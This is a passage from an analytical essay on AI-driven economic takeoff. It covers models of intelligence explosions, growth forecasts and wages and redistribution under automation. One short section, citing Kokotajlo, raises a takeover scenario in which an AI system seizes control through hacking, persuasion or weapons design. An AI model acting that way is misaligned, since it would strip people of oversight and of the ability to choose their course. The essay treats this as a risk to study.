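The idea production function introduced earlier, α × S^λ × A^φ, includes both effects. S is again research effort, but for AI research A can stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models then add AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research, research effort is the computing power they run on, C, times their efficiency:

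S = C × A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

new efficiency per year = α × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = α × C^λ × A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ + φ is above 1, even without more computer chips, and slows down if the sum is below 1.

Suppose λ + φ is 1.5 and the first doubling of AI efficiency takes a year. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next one takes 71% as long. The doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years, because 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + … adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.71). If λ + φ is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, take 3.3 years in the first case and 75 years in the second.

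The economy-wide estimates used earlier, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, make λ + φ equal −1, so each doubling would take four times as long as the last. Software research seems to be more productive than that. Researchers usually measure its productivity by the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

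*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate of the ratio with earlier ones. The last column below follows from the equation with λ set to 1.

| Field | λ / (1 − φ) | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
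| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values both above and below it. The figures also come from periods when the researchers were human and their number grew gradually. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns against predicting the future directly from such growth rates. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers, many of them might duplicate each other's work or have to wait for results they needed before starting.

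### How long each round of improvement takes

In the equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but in practice developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, efficiency cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large each generation's gains are.

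A minimum generation time rules out the mathematical singularity, but it would not make the takeoff slow unless the minimum were long. In the example above, with λ + φ at 1.5, the eighth doubling takes about a month. Suppose each generation takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency. Progress then stops accelerating after about 3.2 years, when AI is 256 times as efficient as at the start, and continues at one doubling a month, which is a 4,096-fold gain in the following year.

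Generation times vary with the kind of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving how a model is initially trained takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the quickest kinds of improvement would soon run out if nothing else changed, because they cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

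He suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI took over research from people, then continue at a fast but constant rate once machines were doing all the research. Eventually it would level off, perhaps well short of perfect intelligence, because the available chips, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could limit it.

Ord also points out that the standard equation describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. The laboratory gets more and more AI researchers, but they don't become more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

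### Experiments and unautomated research

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training.

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, extra AI researchers contribute less. Suppose labour provides a share s of research effort and experiments provide the rest, so that S = (C × A)^s × E^(1−s), where E is the computing power for experiments. The condition for acceleration becomes

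λ × s + φ > 1

If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and labour's share is one-half, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1 and progress no longer accelerates. If labour's share is one-third, the sum falls to 0.83 and each doubling takes 12% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so a one-third share is a realistic possibility.

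In the formula, more thinking can still partly make up for fewer experiments. If researchers and experiments had to increase together, extra AI researchers would add nothing without more experiments. One attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Better algorithms might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them.

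Some algorithms also work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has recently raised efficiency 2.5-fold each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this is true of algorithms in general, AI researchers could discover excellent methods that achieve little until somebody builds more data centres. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for other kinds.

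Research tasks that AI cannot do are another constraint, and the weak-links model applies to them too. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats enough mediocre researchers as a substitute for any brilliant one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, from its efficiency, meaning how much it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Progress can accelerate without full automation if the share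 of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates that speed from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power.

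On his central estimates, capability is improving more than three times as fast as the condition requires, while efficiency is improving barely fast enough. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, mainly because capability was improving so quickly.

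Better estimates of efficiency progress may do the most to narrow this down. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The finding that capability is not the bottleneck depends on METR's tasks resembling real AI research. METR chose tasks it could score, whereas much of research is deciding what to work on. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, which probably makes an explosion look easier than it is.

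### Slower loops through chips and the economy

If software research cannot keep accelerating by itself, other kinds of research might help. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which could run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

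In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This condition matters because much of the disagreement among economists and AI researchers is about how fast the remaining tasks will become automatable.

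Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements rather than results from a model. The loops that seem most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because new chip factories take years to build and software does not. If a software explosion failed, progress could still accelerate more slowly, over years.

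### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how useful AI would have to be for its own progress to accelerate with no extra people or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. In recent years, research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, so those 7 points would have to lead to almost three times as much effective research, or about 15% more per point.

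Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than a model the company released in February 2025, when evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

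The conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would lower the 9% figure to about 4%. However, one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, so the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones.

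Outsiders have to rely heavily on what laboratories report about themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August.

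These figures all point the same way, but none shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. Spending on AI is an input to research. Lines of code are closer to an output, but the study of GitHub developers discussed earlier found that a 180% rise in saved changes led to only 30% more releases. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but as Tadepalli notes, it publishes only overall shares. Nobody outside the company can check the ratings or tell which tasks are not yet automated.

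A burst of progress could also end quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves people to climb for the rest. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Rapid gains over a few months would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration unless AI was also getting better at the harder kinds of research.

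### Fast capability and fast adoption

Faster AI research might do little for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful for most other work. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, so it might become superhuman at these while remaining mediocre at running a hospital ward. Ord similarly argues that METR's time horizon could become infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests but could not learn a new job.

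Adoption can also lag behind capability. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and social transformation as separate stages that can each move at their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

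If AI's capability and adoption both grew quickly, AI might go from matching people to far surpassing them within months, and firms would put it to work about as quickly as they could buy computers and robots. This is the most likely route to a fast economic takeoff. The speed at which factories could multiply would still limit output, but they would have better designs to build from.

If AI capability grew fast but adoption was slow, laboratories could have superhuman AI while most people's work and incomes barely changed. If AI became able to do every task tomorrow and firms handed over a twentieth of them each year, full automation would take twenty years. Most of the gain in output would come near the end, because the tasks not yet automated would hold back the rest. In this scenario, changing a law or building more robots could raise output quickly, because neither would require further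 inventions.

Slow progress in capability with fast adoption is closest to what Christiano meant by a slow takeoff. Each new ability would spread through the economy soon after it appeared, so output would rise noticeably before AI could do everything. People might be better off for much of the transition than with a sudden breakthrough that sat unused. If adoption were also slow, AI might, like electricity or computers, only help keep growth near its usual rate for decades.

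The two speeds affect each other. Customer revenue helps pay for chips, so slow adoption can hold back capability. Local opposition holds it back more directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Capability also affects adoption, because a system that can learn a job from ordinary instructions is much easier to adopt than one that requires a firm to reorganise around it.

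Once AI is good enough, the speed of adoption may matter more for abundance. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the transformation but, unlike fully automating production, might not be enough to cause it. An economy could therefore become very rich without an intelligence explosion if machines eventually did all the work of making things. If an intelligence explosion were confined to laboratories, most goods would remain as scarce as before.

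### When the decisive change comes before growth

Kokotajlo argues that output is a poor measure of takeoff because the most important change may happen before growth speeds up. He is concerned with when people lose the ability to prevent a disaster or choose a different course. An AI system, or a small group that controlled one, might take that ability away by breaking into computer networks, persuading officials or designing weapons, none of which requires first doubling the world's production of goods.

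Faster progress makes this more plausible because it increases the value of a small lead. If AI doubles in efficiency every year, a laboratory six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals'. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as efficient. Ord warns that this could produce a winner-takes-all contest, and Cunningham and colleagues add that political leaders could use a temporary surge in power to take over institutions.

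If Kokotajlo is right, a few people or machines could gain control of the future economy while growth still looked normal, and so decide before abundance arrived who would benefit from it.

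## How long slow and fast paths take to reach abundance

Abundance cannot arrive until machines and factories have multiplied enough to produce it. When that happens depends on when growth speeds up and how quickly output doubles afterward.

### Four doublings in fifteen years

Suppose world output takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one. This is a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. Growth averages 9% a year during the first doubling, then 19%, 41% and 100%. After 15 years, output is 16 times as large as at the start, an increase that would take 140 years at 2% annual growth.

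The next table compares this path with others. It assumes that one-year doublings, once they start, continue at the same pace.

| Path | Years to 4 times present output | Years to 16 times | Years to 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff, 2% growth | 70 | 140 | 233 |
| No takeoff, 3% growth | 47 | 94 | 156 |
| Slow takeoff | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Same start, but no doubling takes less than three years | 12 | 18 | 26 |
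| Fast takeoff, starting now | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Fast takeoff after ten more years of 2% growth | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The three-year limit in the fourth row is Binder's slowest doubling time for an automated economy. His fastest estimate that includes construction delays is 1.2 years, so one-year doublings would require better technology as well as full automation.

In the last row, a fast takeoff that begins ten years from now reaches every level at about the same time as a slow takeoff that begins today. People would still be better off on the slow path in the meantime. After eight years, their output would be double today's, while output on the fast path, still waiting for takeoff, would be 17% above today's.

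Output overstates what people receive when an economy is investing heavily. If investment rose from a quarter of output to half, consumption would be only 2.7 times its present level when output had quadrupled. This matters little on the slow-takeoff path, because consumption would quadruple about a year after output did.

Only the first stage of this "slow" path has a modern precedent, and only in individual countries. China grew roughly 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries, and the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. The American economy grew only about 4% a year even in the boom years between 1951 and 1973.

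Many economists expect a much slower path. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by Timothy Taylor of Conversable Economist, is typical. Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. He suggests that electricity, antibiotics and computers may all have been needed just to maintain that rate.

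Taylor cites Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, assuming such labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. That result fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2. The draft discussed earlier used 0.3 and estimated an 18% gain from automating a third of the economy. Taylor expects changes of this size to take a few decades. Over thirty years, a 19% gain would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

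### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole process, including how automation feeds back into research. In their model, the economy invests 20% of its output in capital and spends another fixed share on research. The research produces ideas, which get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured. Ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

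The model runs with two sets of numbers. One continues the pattern of automation in American private business since 1950. The other applies the computer sector's record since 1987 to the whole economy.

| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy resembles the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
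| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with a constant 2% trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

On the slower path, AI's effect would be hard to detect in economic statistics for decades. Income would be only about 3% above trend in 2040, a gain that an ordinary recession could hide. On the faster path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

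Jones and Tonetti run each version three times, with different assumptions about the last tasks. In one run machines eventually do every task, in another people always do 3% of tasks, and in the third people's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI continues the past trend in automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years but eventually diverge widely. Growth explodes with full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks, growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

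### What drives the gap

The two futures differ in essentially one input, the speed at which machines improve. Faster improvement makes machines cheaper than people at more tasks each year. If the starting rates never changed, the share of tasks that people do would halve in about 41 years in the slower future and 17 years in the faster one. But in the simulations, the rates rise as research speeds up.

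Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback with a number, Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (ℓ + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here ℓ is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of their remaining tasks automated each year, and g is the growth of total output, all at the start. With ℓ at 0.5%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, Φ is about 1 in the first future and 2 in the second. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

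Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth.

A more exact calculation puts Φ at 0.95 in the first future. With population growing by 1% a year, income growth would eventually reach 19% a year, as fast as in the second stage of the slow takeoff above. The modest figures for this century are therefore the start of a very long acceleration, which is slow because people still do tasks that limit output.

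With Φ so close to 1, small changes in the inputs greatly change long-run growth. If tasks were automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, Φ would be about 0.57 and growth would settle at 1.3%. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. The assumption that population grows by 1% a year forever is also doubtful, given the fall in birth rates. With a constant population and Φ below 1, growth would eventually fall to zero.

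The simulated economy only loosely resembles the computer sector. Productivity in that sector grew by 12.8% a year, but the simulated economy starts at only 4.2%, because the model uses only the improvement of machines from the sector's record. Even 4.2% is higher than actual growth since the simulation's 2020 start. American GDP grew by an average of only 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, including population growth. Restarting the simulation in 2026 would move the explosion to the mid-2060s.

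The results have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti estimated that income in 2060 would be 19% above trend in their January 2026 draft and 13% above in their March draft, and Jones's slides from May imply about 15%. The fast future has changed more. According to Bayesian Investor, a later version has growth reaching 13% by 2040, up from nearly 10% in March. The projected gain by 2060 if automation follows past patterns has therefore stayed small across versions, while the projected date of a growth explosion has shifted.

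Jones and Tonetti describe their two futures as extremes and expect the real path to combine them. A forecast on the blog Bayesian Investor is faster than either, with robots able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The blogger argues that historical data cannot show the effect of AI that transfers what it learns from one task to another, especially since the data series end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger also expects that robot software will mainly need more computing power and training data, and that the remaining hardware problems will be ordinary engineering.

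The objection to the data is reasonable, because a machine that can learn many jobs would break the pattern of automating them one at a time. The 2030 date is harder to believe, given how clumsy robots still are and how many the world would need.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

Most experts in the most detailed recent survey expect growth much closer to Jones and Tonetti's first future than to a takeoff. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

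Participants forecast American GDP growth both overall and in a scenario where AI makes rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person could. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows median forecasts for average annual growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | Typical 80% range with rapid progress |
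|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Growth at the top of the economists' range would still be slower than in the first stage of the slow takeoff, and the AI experts' range barely includes that first-stage rate. The medians don't reflect a minority with very different views, including some AI experts who forecast growth well above 10%.

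In written answers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists explained why they expected only 3.5% growth even when machines can do most tasks better than people. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That last argument has the same weakness as Clancy's appeal to history.

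Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Bayesian Investor, by contrast, describes the dispute with Jones as almost entirely about when robots will be good enough. Both may be right, because the survey's rapid scenario covers "most" tasks and leaves participants to decide what happens to the rest, which are the tasks that hold back growth in the weak-links model.

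Other published estimates are lower still. Karger and colleagues cite a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic research group, that AI will raise the level of American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. They also cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than the length of a takeoff. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes machines automating AI research during 2027. The 2023 survey of AI researchers discussed earlier gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. These are different milestones, and *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, not a median forecast. Still, a twenty-year difference in starting dates would affect the arrival of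 abundance more than the speed of takeoff would, since slow and fast takeoffs reach four times present output only ten years apart.

### What the data show so far

American statistics show no sign that even a slow takeoff has begun. Total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. The spread of information technology in the late 1990s raised that growth rate by about 0.65 percentage points. Economists in the survey expect AI to raise it by roughly half that amount by 2030 and by about the full amount by 2050.

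A five-year average would hide a change that began only in the past few months, but GDP growth of 9% a year would soon be hard to miss.

Firms are adopting AI faster than it is affecting output. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 10% two years later. The survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, so these figures measure how widely AI has spread but not how much work it does. This fits the earlier survey of executives, in which nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment.

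The price of AI is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis studied the market in which firms buy AI and found that the price of a given level of machine intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold (abstract reprinted in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*).

Employment data are harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether employers used AI, so something else may have caused it.

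The data so far are evidence against Jones and Tonetti's second future, in which growth should already have passed 4%. They are consistent with the first, which looks almost the same as ordinary growth at this stage. A later takeoff also remains possible, because growth depends on how much work AI can do when firms adopt it, and that is changing quickly.

### Which standard arrives when

The world already produces enough to meet the needs standard, so meeting it does not have to wait for any of these paths. For the affluence standard, the best available target is Malerba and Oswald's fourfold rise in output. The near-free standard has no fixed level of output, but a hundredfold rise is a reasonable marker, provided machines do nearly all the work. In the case calculated earlier from Jones and Tonetti's equations, machines doing 99% of tasks would raise output 85-fold.

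The table applies each growth path to the whole world. It counts years from 2026, but the dates for the two simulations also account for their start in 2020.

| Path | Affluence standard | Near-free standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 2090s | Not reached by growth alone |
| Economists' forecast with rapid AI progress, 3.5% | Mid-2060s | Not by 2050 |
| AI continues past automation | About 2080 | 22nd century at the earliest |
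| Whole economy resembles the computer sector | 2040s | Late 2050s or 2060s, if machines can do nearly everything |
| Slow takeoff starting now | Late 2030s | Mid-2040s to early 2050s |
| Fast takeoff starting in 2036 | Late 2030s | Early 2040s |

The dates for the affluence standard are probably too early for the poorest countries. Jones and Tonetti modelled the United States, and the survey covered only American growth. A poor country could fall behind if it lacked the electricity or money to use the new machines, but it could also catch up faster than the table implies by importing them.

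Economists in the survey do not expect the near-free standard by 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. In that case, their median forecast is that 55% of American adults will still be working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in early 2025. They attribute about half of the fall to AI and the rest to causes such as an ageing population.

In the slow takeoff, the first doubling takes eight of the twelve years needed to reach the affluence standard. During those eight years, the economy grows at a rate that some countries have achieved by building ordinary factories and adopting existing technology. If the first doubling took six years instead of eight, every later milestone would come two years sooner. Shortening the last one-year doubling could save at most a year.

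## Who receives the output, and what stays scarce

Total output could rise a hundredfold while most people received none of the gain. People now get their share mainly by working. Pay has made up around 60% of American GDP for more than a century (Kulveit, Douglas et al., *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). If machines did the work, people would need some other claim on output, such as ownership of capital or a right to public payments.

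### Wages when machines can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if computing power (compute) could do all economically valuable work. For physical jobs, he counts the energy they take as part of compute and assumes computers can control the necessary machines.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, is essential to growth. Output cannot keep rising unless the economy does more of this work or the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, literature and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. He called this "accessory work" in his July 2025 draft.

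As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all bottleneck work. If an essential task were left to people alone, it would eventually become so valuable that automating it would justify using any finite amount of compute. People may keep some supplementary work, because enough of them do it cheaply that compute is more useful elsewhere.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

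Y = A × (Q + Σ cᵢ × Hᵢ)

Q is total compute, A is the output from one unit of it, and Hᵢ is the number of people with skill i. The compute needed to replace one of those people, at the most demanding task they can do, is cᵢ. An extra worker therefore adds as much as the compute that could replace them, and earns

wᵢ = A × cᵢ

Suppose a unit of compute produces $20,000 of output a year. If it takes one unit to replace a bookkeeper and five to replace a surgeon, the bookkeeper earns $20,000 and the surgeon $100,000. As compute grows, these wages stop rising, but they do not fall to zero, because compute that replaces a person could have produced something else. Supplementary work pays less than the compute needed to replace the worker could produce, since otherwise compute would take it over.

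Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at least 10¹⁵. On those figures, eight billion people can perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so compute would have to grow 8,000-fold before labour's share fell to half. Ten more doublings would reduce it to about 0.1%, even though total wages had not fallen.

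Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot push total wages below their pre-AGI level, because workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. Employers outside the zone would have to pay workers at least what they could earn inside it.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would necessarily benefit workers. People in the separate zone would also need land and minerals, and would have to bid for them against the machine economy. Restrepo concedes this but replies that wages and income from land would still rise in total, though that would not help people who rent.

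### Wages during the transition

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy that starts with machines doing about 60% of tasks. In the model, automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, but it also raises them by encouraging investment in machines that make the remaining human work more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is faster.

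| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of people's remaining tasks a year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

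After a wage collapse, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. With the paper's parameter values, that is about 36% of the starting wage, while output in the baseline AGI scenario goes on to grow by 18% a year.

The collapsed wage equals what people in the model would earn without machines, so Korinek and Suh's result is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee, which only rules out wages below that level. For people working now, the fall from today's wage matters more.

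If some tasks always remain for people, the same parameter values imply that wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, wages collapse and stay down. Jones and Tonetti's starting rates, 1.7% and 4%, are well below both figures, so a moderately fast transition could be good for wages for a long time. These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on how much people invest and how productive machines are.

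Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover even after full automation if AI also speeds up technological progress. Scarce minerals or land would instead hold wages down. If such resources received 10% of income, wages would peak after about ten years even under business as usual. The paper does not combine these two effects, so it leaves open which would be stronger.

A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then keep growing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose nearly everything it could have produced. Letting machines do the work and sharing the proceeds would leave far more for everyone.

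### Sharing part of a larger output

If output per person is m times today's and governments share a fraction t of it equally, everyone receives t × m times today's average income. At ten times today's output per person, sharing a tenth would give everyone today's world average of about $26,000 a year. The table shows the share needed at other levels of output, including for the $60,000 used earlier as a rough target for the affluence standard.

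| Output per person compared with today | Share needed to give everyone $26,000 | Share needed to give everyone $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | Impossible |
| 4 times | 25% | 58% |
| 10 times | 10% | 23% |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.3% |

Rich countries already collect about a third of their output in taxes, so the tax shares required at tenfold output would not be unusually high. But the tax would have to fall mainly on capital, because wages would be a small part of income.

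The transfer could slow growth. In the earlier example of an automated economy that invests half its output and grows by 45% a year, paying for the transfer entirely out of investment would cut growth to 35%. If the money came out of the owners' consumption instead, growth would stay at 45%.

The arithmetic also assumes that the whole world shares its output. If each country shared only a tenth of its own output, a country that now produces $5,000 per person would pay each citizen $5,000 after a tenfold rise in output. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect such countries to fall further behind under full automation. These countries can catch up by importing technology that makes their large workforces more productive, but this would slow or stop once machines could operate without workers.

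Such a country could import robots, but it would have to pay for them with capital or natural resources. For every country to reach the affluence standard, transfers between countries would therefore probably have to be far larger than today's foreign aid.

### Whether people could keep their share

Owning capital would give people a claim on output that did not depend on annual budgets, but few people own much. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

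Trammell and Patel think that without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for income under full automation might settle at around 0.95. It would be higher if the rich continued to save more and earn better returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They therefore want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A tax in one country would be easy to avoid if capital grew quickly. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and, when one raises its tax, sends all new investment to the other. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take no more than a year. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, cautions that the essay combines several separate questions, including how fast equipment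 wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

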